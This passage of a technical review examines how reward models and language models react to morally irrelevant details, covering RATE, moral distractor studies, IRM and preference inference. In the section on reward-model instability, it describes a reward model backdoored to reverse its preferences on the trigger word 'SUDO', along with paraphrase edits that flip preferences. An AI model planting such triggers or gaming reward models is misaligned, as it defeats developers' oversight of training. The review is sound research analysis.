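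In the experiment with vowels, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly wrong. So did the simplest estimate, which compares the average reward of reviews that begin with a vowel and reviews that don't. A second test measured the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative and whose output should not depend on length. The researchers selected reviews so that the longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the simple comparison showed a larger effect of length. The estimate from single rewrites was much closer to the truth but still drifted, while RATE's did not.

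Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. The effect of length was much smaller than in the simple comparison, and they conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of how people measure it. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model can give them higher scores without rewarding length itself. Length bias could still be harmful, because RATE gives only an average effect, which could be zero for a model that rewards padding in some answers and penalises it in others.

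The choice of measurement affects how successful an attempt to remove a bias appears. One of the reward models had additional training to correct several biases of another, including its preference for longer answers. When measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the correction may have made the model penalise complex answers.

RATE measures reward models rather than training them, but the same reasoning applies to training data. If a tie pairs an original answer with a rewrite, the two also differ in the rewriter's habits. A tie between a rewrite and a rewrite of that rewrite would have those habits on both sides. Crome achieves some of this balance by having improved rewrites beat the originals and worsened rewrites lose to them, so Gemini's style is on the winning side about half the time if the two kinds are equally common. The hotel and emoji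 experiments avoid the problem because a program makes the changes, but this works only for features that a program can edit.

Rewriting twice doesn't cancel changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose GPT-4o adds an example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens an answer. If the reward model gives a point for the example and nothing for length, RATE will estimate that length adds a point. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and making the instructions more precise, but they concede that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

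Moral stories are likely to have many such changes. When a language model rewrites Tom's story with Kevin as the narrator, it may make Tom sound colder, and when it makes Tom the narrator again, it may add an excuse. RATE would count both changes as effects of the narrator. This could be correct, because a counterfactual pair includes every change the nuisance variable causes, and the real Tom might have made the same excuse.

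## Changing morally irrelevant details to test moral judgments

Rewriting a moral story can change more than intended, such as when a version that makes Tom the narrator also gives him an excuse. A tester can avoid this by leaving the story unchanged and putting something unrelated before it.

Shaw and colleagues designed a test of this kind, modelled on the experiments in which smells and noise seemed to affect people's behaviour. They collected 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 pictures, with each kind split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man who smells of urine and old sweat grabs the reader's sleeve outside a railway station. In a neutral one, the reader comes home from a party and untangles an elaborate hairdo.

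### Unpleasant texts before a moral question

The texts came from a psychological database of short personal stories that people had rated for pleasantness. To keep the texts morally irrelevant, Shaw and colleagues removed stories with a moral lesson and stories about extreme events such as the death of a relative, because a bereaved person may be excused from ordinary duties. They also put the word "Later" between the text and the moral question. They decided which stories to remove by reading them, and acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on the context.

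The main test used 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them. A model's score is p_f / (p_f + p_v), where p_f is the probability it assigns to the action that follows a moral rule and p_v is the probability it assigns to the action that breaks it. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
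|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise shifts of over 30%, which come from Llama, the smallest of the four models. Llama's score fell by 29.7 points after an unpleasant text, but it also fell by 20.5 points after a neutral one, so the unpleasantness accounts for only about 9 points of the drop. Llama apparently has trouble with any long, irrelevant text before a question. Qwen3-4B's results are better evidence of an emotional effect, because neutral texts hardly changed its score and unpleasant ones lowered it by 12 points. Pictures changed scores by less than 2 points.

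The wording of the question makes these results harder to interpret. The models had to answer "Which of the following would you do?" with A or B. When the researchers let Qwen3-4B reason first, it sometimes treated the distractor as a clue to what a person in that situation was likely to do. In one case it suggested that an untidy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood. A bad mood can affect what someone will do even if it doesn't change what they should do, so the models may partly have been predicting behavior rather than making moral judgments.

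Shaw and colleagues also asked about other people's actions, which avoids this ambiguity. On 500 short questions, such as whether a given act is wrong, unpleasant texts raised Qwen3-4B's average probability for "It's wrong" from 11.9% to 33.1%. For GPT-4.1, unpleasant texts raised the probability from 29.0% to 32.8%, but neutral texts raised it more, to 35.5%, so the unpleasantness probably did not cause GPT-4.1's increase.

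The last test used 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Adding a distractor did not significantly change GPT-4.1's verdicts. But the average probability that Qwen3-4B gave to the verdict that only the poster was at fault fell from 48.5% with no distractor to 22.1% after a neutral text and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. The 36-point drop with an unpleasant text is larger than the one that Shaw and colleagues emphasise. Qwen3-4B also became more lenient towards the poster, contrary to their general finding that unpleasant texts make models more disapproving.

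Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context reduced the effect of unpleasant texts on Qwen3-4B from 11.9 points to 1.8 in the main test, but Llama still lost 31.1 points. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering reduced its loss from 7.4 points to 1.2 on a sample of 50 scenarios.

### Asking for the morally relevant features

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used the same texts and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a story rather than give a verdict.

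GPT-5.4 wrote the 1,000 stories, which cover five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in four areas of life. Each model received every story on its own and in five altered conditions. Three conditions put one of Shaw and colleagues' texts before the story, and a fourth put an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot there. In the fifth, GPT-5.4 had added irrelevant details to the story itself.

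To compare two lists, a program converts each feature into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning, and measures how alike two features are by their cosine similarity (at most 1). For every feature a in list A, the program finds the most similar feature b in list B, and then averages:

S(A, B) = average over a in A of [max over b in B of cos(a, b)].

The average similarity between the models' answers to altered and unaltered stories ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Kilov and colleagues calculated a floor for each model from its answers to 500 pairs of unrelated stories. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and every score was at least about 0.16 above the model's own floor. But the number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. Kilov and colleagues suggest that the distractions changed how finely the models divided up the same moral content, but they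 cannot rule out that some of the content changed too.

Only the added details were checked for irrelevance. A program first used a standard dictionary to calculate the ratio of moral to non-moral words in each story, and accepted an edited story only if the edit had lowered this ratio. GPT-5.4 then added details that might matter morally in other circumstances but supposedly not in this story. Two experts read a sample of the results and stopped after 30 stories, when they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

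The word count is a weak check because it measures how common moral words are, not what they imply. Suppose a story has 20 moral words and 80 others, a ratio of 0.25. Adding 3 moral words and 27 others lowers the ratio to 23/107, or about 0.21, so the program would accept the edit even if those 3 words reversed the verdict.

One of the study's examples is questionable because the added detail may be morally relevant. Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her elderly relatives, while her father wants the family to keep sharing the work. The edited version adds that Anika is a nurse. Some readers would say that a nurse has more of a duty to care for her relatives because she is better able to, or that she can better judge whether an agency is good enough. A model that listed her job as relevant could lose points for a reasonable answer.

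### Why the two studies disagree

Kilov and colleagues reused the distractors from Shaw and colleagues, so the choice of distractors cannot explain the disagreement. The models partly explain it. Three of the four in the earlier study have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and they answered immediately. All eight in the later study are stronger and reasoned at length before answering. The earlier study's results suggest that both model strength and reasoning matter, because GPT-4.1 was much more stable than the small models and reasoning made Qwen3-4B more stable.

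The two studies also measured different things. A model can list the same considerations every time but weigh them differently. It might always mention Tom's promise, his need for money and Kevin's day of carrying boxes alone, yet blame Tom after a pleasant text and excuse him after an unpleasant one. Shaw and colleagues found some evidence of this. They classified the moral values that models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on Reddit posts. The distractors typically changed the scores for these values by less than 2%, even for models whose verdicts changed a lot.

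The two studies also set very different thresholds for success. Shaw and colleagues counted any statistically significant change as an effect. With thousands of comparisons, even GPT-4.1's drop from 99.8% to 98.8% was significant. Kilov and colleagues only required a model's two answers about one story to be more alike than its answers about two unrelated stories, which is easy to achieve. Suppose a model lists ten features after reading about the drunk man. Nine match features on its original list with a similarity of 0.86, and the tenth, about the drunk man's behaviour, has a best match of 0.6. The average is 0.834, well above every floor for unrelated stories, even though the model has counted the distractor as part of the moral problem.

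The scores would be easier to interpret with a ceiling, meaning the similarity between two answers to exactly the same story. If the ceiling were 0.86, a score of 0.85 would mean that the distractor had almost no effect, but if it were 0.95, the same score would mean that the effect was considerable. Kilov and colleagues report no ceiling. They did show that the measure can detect failure, because a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored near or below the average floor in several conditions. But a model that weak might also give inconsistent answers to an unaltered story.

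The two studies are compatible. The stronger models seem to recognise roughly the same moral issues with or without a distraction, but nobody has yet tested whether their verdicts are equally stable under the same distractions.

### Small edits and a change of narrator

The distractors in both studies are obviously separate from the stories. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited the stories themselves. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash make several versions of each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Some versions differed only by a small edit, such as removing a background sentence, changing the weather or adding a piece of trivia. Others changed how the story was told. One removed all Reddit jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", and another retold the events in the third person, calling the poster "the main person".

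Four other models then judged who was at fault. The table shows how often each model's verdict differed from the one it usually gave to the original post. The first column shows the share of original posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same.

| Model | Original post, three runs | Small edits | Retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
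| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Verdicts changed after small edits 7.5% of the time on average, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude is largely within the models' ordinary randomness, averaging 8.3%. This comparison makes the models look too stable, because the 8.3% counts a post if any of three runs disagrees, whereas the 7.5% compares a single new verdict with the majority of three. If a model's runs vary between two verdicts on a post, a new run is only one third to two thirds as likely to differ from the majority as three runs are to disagree. The fair benchmark is therefore between 2.8% and 5.5%, so small edits probably did change a few verdicts.

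The retellings had a much larger effect, but the change of narrator may not be the main reason. The "Am I at fault?" version keeps the original post's narrator but still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. For both retellings, the researchers also replaced the instructions and renamed the verdicts, so "You're the Asshole" became a phrase such as "At Fault". Some verdicts may have changed because of these new labels or the missing Reddit jargon.

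Another of their experiments, which changed only the instructions for 100 unedited posts, supports this suspicion. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. These posts included more borderline cases than usual, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that instructions alone can have a large effect. Reasoning helped much less here than it did with unpleasant texts. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it.

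To keep the edits morally irrelevant, the researchers told Gemini not to change relationships, intentions or outcomes when it altered a detail. Two reviewers then read 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. They agreed much less about accidental changes. One reviewer found some in 19 posts and the other in 8. They gave the same answer on 75 of the 100 posts, which means they both found changes in only one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly affect how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem, and that both can matter morally.

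The researchers deliberately made some edits that might be morally relevant. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault in the original version. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, those three models blamed him. His behaviour towards his girlfriend was the same in both versions, but a reader might infer something about his attitude to her from his confidence, so the change of verdict is not clearly a mistake.

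### Emotion and closeness as legitimate reasons

Sauter and Schirmer instead treat emotional details and personal closeness as relevant context. They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to help others. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Depending on the version, the text adds that killing him could prevent further crimes, describes the hostages' screams, or replaces the hostages with "your family".

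Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to stated benefits and least to closeness. The order was reversed for the people surveyed, with emotional details in between at 10.5 points.

Sauter and Schirmer chose these three factors because research in psychology had shown that they affect human moral judgment. This criterion is too broad to be a test of moral relevance, because the order of scenarios and the wording of the disease problem also affect human judgment, and few people would call those relevant.

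Their study also has no comparison with irrelevant additions, as they acknowledge. This matters because neutral texts alone shifted GPT-4.1's responses by as much as 6.5 points in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues. The missing comparison is less of a problem for closeness, since replacing "a group of hostages" with "your family" barely changes the length of the text. The other two versions add about ten words or more to a 36-word story.

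One can accept both studies' views of emotion, because the drunk man at the station has nothing to do with the later dilemma, whereas the screams come from the people the act would save. But the screams add little information, since any reader would assume that hostages are terrified. Shaw and colleagues define a distractor as emotional context that adds no facts that would change the moral calculation, and the screams arguably fit this definition. A model that ignored them would be robust by that standard, but by the other standard it might show what Sauter and Schirmer call "contextual blindness", the failure to respond to morally significant differences between cases.

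### The same answer to everything

A model that gives every story the same verdict is perfectly invariant, so it passes any test of this kind, however poor its judgment.

Real models can come close to this. On the Reddit posts that Shaw and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 gave an average probability of 87% to the verdict that only the other party was at fault. Its stability on those posts may therefore come partly from its tendency to favor the poster. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that this was the models' most common verdict and also the most stable. Edits changed it 8.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the verdict that nobody was at fault.

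Kilov and colleagues note that a model with generic, template-like answers would get a perfect similarity score of 1. Their floor, which measures the similarity between a model's answers to unrelated stories, partly guards against this. If a model lists "honesty, fairness, harm" for every story, its floor is also 1, so its score doesn't exceed the floor and it fails. But a model that identified only the most obvious issue in each story would have a low floor and a high score, and would pass despite missing everything else. Kilov and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the quality of some answers to the unaltered stories.

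A more systematic solution is to include pairs of scenarios that deserve different verdicts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for most parts of ETHICS. For several parts, they required the paired scenarios to differ by only a few character insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps. A model that gives the same answer to both scenarios in every pair gets 50% of the individual scenarios right but none of the complete pairs.

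Tom's story could be used in both ways. Changing his friend's name from Kevin to Darius should not change the verdict, if names are irrelevant. Adding that Kevin had called on Friday to say he no longer needed help should change it. A model that always blames Tom passes only the first test, while one that changes its verdict after every edit passes only the second.

### Training models to give stable verdicts

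Little published work seems to train a model on moral verdicts and also penalise it for reacting to irrelevant changes. The methods for toxicity and preference labels would be easy to adapt. A developer could add each distractor to scenarios with known verdicts and apply logit pairing to the versions with and without it. The pairs in ETHICS instead teach a model to respond to small changes that matter.

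In the closest recent example, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a language model write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for writing the better ones. Its ratings of argument quality resembled those of human annotators. After training, its verdicts were more consistent under reordering, but its moral judgment did not improve.

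One variant of the training used artificial dilemmas, and another let the judge see the model's reasoning. Both improved consistency as much as the original method did, but they also made the model more inclined to agree with users. A developer who measured only consistency would have had no reason to prefer the original method.

Sensitivity can also be reduced without further training. Sauter and Schirmer did this in Llama-3.1-8B by changing the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. For each dilemma, they subtracted these numbers for the basic version from those for the version with, say, stated benefits. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the added context had made the model more willing to break the rule. This average, s, represents the effect of the added context. While the model reads a new prompt, a program replaces its internal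 state h with

h + α · s,

and then rescales the result to its original length. A negative α makes the model less sensitive to that kind of context, and a positive one makes it more sensitive.

In tests on 32 new dilemmas, the average shift caused by stated benefits was about 0.089 + 0.022α, so it disappeared at an α of roughly −4. At that setting, the model's accuracy on the part of ETHICS about everyday morality fell from 70.8% to 66.7%. The average effect of emotional details disappeared at an α of only about −1, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. At an α of −5 for these details, accuracy fell to 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

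## Whether the irrelevant features can be found from data alone

Most of the methods so far need someone to list the features that should not affect the output or, as with Crome's list of qualities, the ones that should. The list can be incomplete or wrong. A program that found the irrelevant features from the texts and their labels would avoid this problem, and researchers have tried several ways of building one.

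### Correlation does not identify irrelevance

The simplest method is to check which words correlate with the label. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues argued that all such correlations are spurious, because the rest of a sentence can always change what a word contributes. For example, "amazing" usually indicates a favourable review, but not when it follows "not". *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines this argument using a tiny invented language.

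Every sentence in the language names a food, says that it "is" or "isn't" something, and ends with an adjective, as in "The pizza is delicious" or "The sushi isn't disappointing". Whether the sentence is favourable depends only on the verb and the adjective. The food and the label occur together with these probabilities:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
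| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are favourable, compared with 20% of those about sushi. The word "pizza" therefore predicts the label well, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of the favourable sentences are "The food is delicious" and half are "The food isn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable ones are "The food is disappointing" and half are "The food isn't delicious". "Delicious" and "isn't" each appear in half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones, so neither word predicts the label on its own. But replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", or "isn't" with "is", reverses the label.

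This second case requires a perfect balance. If only 10% of the sentences with each label contained "isn't", "delicious" would appear in 90% of the favourable sentences and 10% of the unfavourable ones, so it would correlate with the label more strongly than "pizza" does. Eisenstein points out that the balance becomes less likely as a language gets more rules. In real data, almost every word is therefore correlated with the label to some extent, whether or not it matters.

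A program can do better by using all the words together. The food doesn't improve its prediction when it already has the verb and the adjective, so it can learn to ignore the food. But this method finds only the features that the annotators ignored. If they had been more generous towards pizza, the food would still improve the prediction and the program would keep using it.

Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious feature in a meaningful way requires knowledge of the subject. For example, we know that actors' names should not determine whether a film review is favourable, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

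### Words that a classifier relies on

A developer can also start from a trained classifier and ask which words it uses. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, look for features that are correlated with the label in the training data but would not be in ideal data, which experts would sample and label carefully. Their method has four steps:

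1. Collect test texts, preferably difficult ones.
2. For each text, find the training examples that most influenced the classifier's prediction.
3. Find the words in those examples that were most responsible for the influence, and count how often each word comes up.
4. Change the suspicious words in the test texts and see whether the predictions change.

For example, if a classifier labels "Yo! That's sick" as toxic, the method might trace the mistake to the exclamation mark in the training example "Shut up!"

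One test used 100 film reviews that contained a rating such as "8/10". The best version of the method ranked a rating among its five most suspicious words for 99% of the reviews. When the researchers replaced the ratings with misleading ones, 38% of the predictions changed. But a rating of 8/10 is a strong sign that a review is favourable, and nothing in the data marks it as irrelevant. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call it an artifact because they assume the task is to judge a review from the rest of its text.

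They then applied the method to hate speech, using tweets from the smaller of the two collections Sap and colleagues had studied. Before looking at the results, they excluded every word in a hate-speech lexicon, because those words do indicate toxicity. Among the tweets the classifier got wrong, the most suspicious remaining items were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, while hiding "you" changed 13.6%, "is" 12.5% and "trash" 5.0%. Hiding a random word changed 1.8%.

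These changes show that the classifier relies on the words, but not that it is wrong to do so. The word "is" should not affect a toxicity score, but "trash" can reasonably do so, because it is a common insult and "white trash" is an insult about both race and class. Excluding the lexicon may also have hidden some of the words that lead the classifier to penalise African American English, since the lexicon probably includes slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed.

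Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted artifacts (neutral adjectives, first names and pronouns) in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 47% of the artifacts with the combined method, 32% when they saw only the most important words in the test review, and 4% when they saw only the influential training examples. A student who knows English can tell that a first name has little to do with whether a film is good, but it would look like as legitimate a predictor as "delicious" from the data alone.

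The researchers consider choosing the test texts the biggest difficulty. The texts must be correctly labeled and include cases where the shortcut fails. If annotators with the same bias label the test texts too, the classifier's biased predictions will count as correct, and its mistakes will not reveal the bias.

### Features inside a reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches a reward model's internal numbers. These are hard to interpret because each one usually reflects several concepts at once. The paper therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts them into a much longer list of 16,384 numbers. Most numbers on this list are zero for any given text, and each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept.

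The researchers looked for edits that reverse a reward model's preference between two answers. They tried three kinds:

- GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the scores, for up to 15 rounds.
- A program added a warning to the better answer, such as that it might be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one.
- A program put the word "SUDO" into the prompt of a model that someone had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when it saw this word.

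Paraphrasing a collection of answers about harmful topics reversed 31% to 53% of the preferences that the four reward models had originally got right. The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell the reversed pairs of answers from the originals. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for one reward model, where guessing would score 50%.

| Edit | Original internal numbers | Sparse autoencoder |
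|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Paraphrases by Claude, not used in training | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added phrases | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Added phrases with new wording | 54.9% | 83.1% |

The sparse autoencoder makes the edits easier to detect. But accuracy fell by 22 points when Claude wrote the paraphrases, so the classifier was probably detecting GPT-4o's style as well as the cause of the reversals.

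Repairing the preferences was harder. The researchers suppressed the 200 features that the edits had activated most. In the deliberately corrupted model, this restored 95.1% of the preferences that "SUDO" had reversed, whereas suppressing 200 random features restored 14.1%. For paraphrases, suppressing the chosen features worked hardly better than suppressing random ones, restoring 35.4% compared with 34.8%.

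The search also depends on people still preferring the same answer after the edit. The paper builds this assumption into its definition of instability but does not report checking it with people. In one example, a user says getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer gently suggests they may be using alcohol to cope with stress, but the paraphrase opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol their "go-to for unwinding". Someone could reasonably find this too breezy for a person with a drinking problem. The added warnings are questionable too, since falsely labelling an answer as misleading makes it worse.

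The researchers call a feature unstable if the edits, on average, greatly change how much it differs between the two answers, so a different choice of edits would give a different list of unstable features. If an edit removed the promise from Tom's story, a feature representing promises could count as unstable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves detecting unstable features without such prior assumptions to future work.

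### Keeping what works in every group

Another method compares several sets of data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures, so the program learns to rely on grass and fails to recognise a cow on a beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference shows that grass is an irrelevant feature, because its relation to the label varies while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries.

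The method, IRM for short, calls each such set of data an environment. It looks for a summary Φ of each item for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that items with the same summary must have the same average label everywhere:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them.

In practice, training minimises

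Σ [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1,

where the sum runs over the environments and R_e(f) is the model's average loss in environment e. The penalty is positive if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment. A model that relies on grass is too confident in the country where 80% of cows are in pastures and not confident enough where 90% are, so it pays a penalty in both.

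Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM by training a model to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They made 25% of the labels wrong and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. Accuracy on the test data was 17.1% for an ordinary model, 66.9% for the IRM model and 73.0% for a model that saw the digits without colour.

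Groups of annotators could also serve as environments. Suppose two groups read stories in which Tom breaks his promise. Kevin is either Tom's friend or his brother, and either Tom or Kevin narrates. All four versions are equally common, and the table shows how often each group calls Tom's act wrong.

| Story | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, Kevin narrates | 70% | 90% |
| Friend, Tom narrates | 50% | 70% |
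| Brother, Kevin narrates | 90% | 70% |
| Brother, Tom narrates | 70% | 50% |

Group A is harsher when Kevin is a brother (80% on average, compared with 60% when he is a friend), and group B is harsher when he is a friend. IRM discards the relationship because it predicts different verdicts in the two groups. It keeps the narrator, which predicts the same verdicts in both groups (80% when Kevin tells the story and 60% when Tom does).

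If the narrator should not count, both groups share a bias that IRM cannot remove, because the method relies on differences between environments and a shared bias produces none. Arjovsky and colleagues come close to this point in an imagined conversation between two students at the end of their paper. One student observes that if people everywhere label items in the same, nearly deterministic way, the relation between items and labels is already stable. The other calls this good news because it explains why ordinary training works so well, but the relation is just as stable when the labels are wrong everywhere in the same way.

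IRM can also discard a morally relevant feature. If group A thought that promises to friends were binding and group B did not, such a promise would predict different verdicts in the two groups, and IRM would treat it as irrelevant. The groups may disagree because one is biased, but they may also have a moral disagreement in which one group is right.

The example works only because both groups blame Tom 70% of the time overall. If group A were 10 points stricter about every story, no summary would have the same average label in both groups. Differences in strictness are common, as Kern and colleagues found when they changed the layout of the annotation form, so a developer would have to correct for them first.

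### Toxicity and the length of a comment

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) applied IRM to classifying comments as toxic. The environments differed in their comments rather than their annotators. Mentioning a particular group matched the label "toxic" 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. The table shows accuracy on the test data.

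| Group mentioned | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with a mental illness or learning disability | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped for three of the four groups, but its accuracy stayed far below the roughly 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate a fully invariant model could reach. They also used the test data to choose the training settings, which a developer could not do for a website that was new to the model.

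To find out which feature IRM had kept, the researchers represented each word in a comment as a list of numbers, then either added or averaged the lists. Both versions carry the same information about the words, but the sum also grows with the length of the comment. IRM's accuracy was 62.3% with the sums and exactly 50%, no better than guessing, with the averages. It had apparently learned to predict toxicity from length, which the researchers say is "clearly not a cause of toxicity". IRM kept length because its relation to the label was similar in both training environments.

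More varied environments might have exposed length as irrelevant, but someone has to create or choose them. Adragna and colleagues built theirs by controlling how often toxic comments mentioned a group, so they had already identified the nuisance variable. Dividing the data at random would not help, because both halves would contain the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing it by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable one. Their guarantee for simple models requires more than 100 environments if each item has 100 features and the model reduces them to 10 dimensions, although two environments were enough in their experiments.

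Later methods try to learn the division. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one from 2022, ZIN, which uses additional information about each item, though someone still has to choose that information.

### One set of labels, several standards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a general reason to expect these failures, though the failures might only mean that researchers have not yet found the right method. They ask whether an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could work out what the person wants.

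They divide the person into two parts. A reward function R represents the person's goals, and a planner p represents everything that turns goals into behaviour, including all the person's biases. If π is the observed behaviour, a pair (p, R) fits the observations when

p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that for every behaviour π and every reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with any goals, provided the observer assumes a strange enough planner.

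Scientists often face several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They consider three absurd pairs:

- The person has no goals and just produces π.
- The person is perfectly rational, and their only goal is to do exactly what π says in each situation.
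- The person is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what would serve their goal, which is to avoid doing what π says.

Adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for π. A few more instructions turn the program for π into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the absurd pairs can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits, and a preference for simplicity cannot rule them out.

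Choosing the simplest explanation does not even distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair in which the goals are reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever goals it is given, and describing this second pair takes only two more minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In one of their examples, an experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these people would have to include how much of each price came from the digits and how much from a liking for chocolate, and their behaviour alone does not contain that information.

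The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. But choosing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

Labels have the same ambiguity, with a moral standard in place of the goals and the annotators' bias in place of the planner. Suppose annotators rate Tom's behaviour from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (very wrong), and their ratings depend on whether he kept his promise and on who tells the story.

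| Story | Recorded rating | Sound standard | Bias | Different standard, no bias | Opposite standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise broken, Kevin narrates | 7 | 5 | +2 | 7 | 1 |
| Promise broken, Tom narrates | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Promise kept, Kevin narrates | 3 | 1 | +2 | 3 | 5 |
| Promise kept, Tom narrates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Three different explanations predict every label exactly. The annotators may have a sound standard that ignores the narrator, but add 2 points out of sympathy when Kevin tells the story. They may instead have no bias, and a standard by which an act is worse when the injured party describes it. Or they may think that keeping promises is wrong and record 8 minus the rating they believe in.

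Simplicity doesn't favour the sound standard, because both explanations of the labels need the same two rules: "5 if Tom broke the promise, 1 if he kept it" and "add 2 if Kevin narrates". The sound standard leaves the second rule out of morality and treats it as a separate bias, while the different standard includes it. The labels are the same either way, so they can't be used to decide between the two standards.

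This ambiguity remains even with complete counterfactual pairs, which would resolve the one that Fawkes and Evans proved by showing whether a model is invariant. The table already contains both members of every pair, and they show that the narrator affects the ratings by 2 points but not whether it should. Asking the annotators to think again would produce more ratings, but these would be better evidence only if they are closer to the right standard.

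### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann don't despair over their result, since a few assumptions about people might be enough to exclude absurd explanations, such as that annotators record the opposite of what they think, and data could supply the rest. They mention several kinds of assumption, which differ in how much they narrow the possible explanations of the table.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and make only random mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes this about annotators who compare two answers. This rules out annotators holding the opposite standard and consistently choosing against it. But if an irrelevant feature consistently shifts ratings by 2 points, that shift is not a random mistake, so a model would treat it as part of the annotators' standard.

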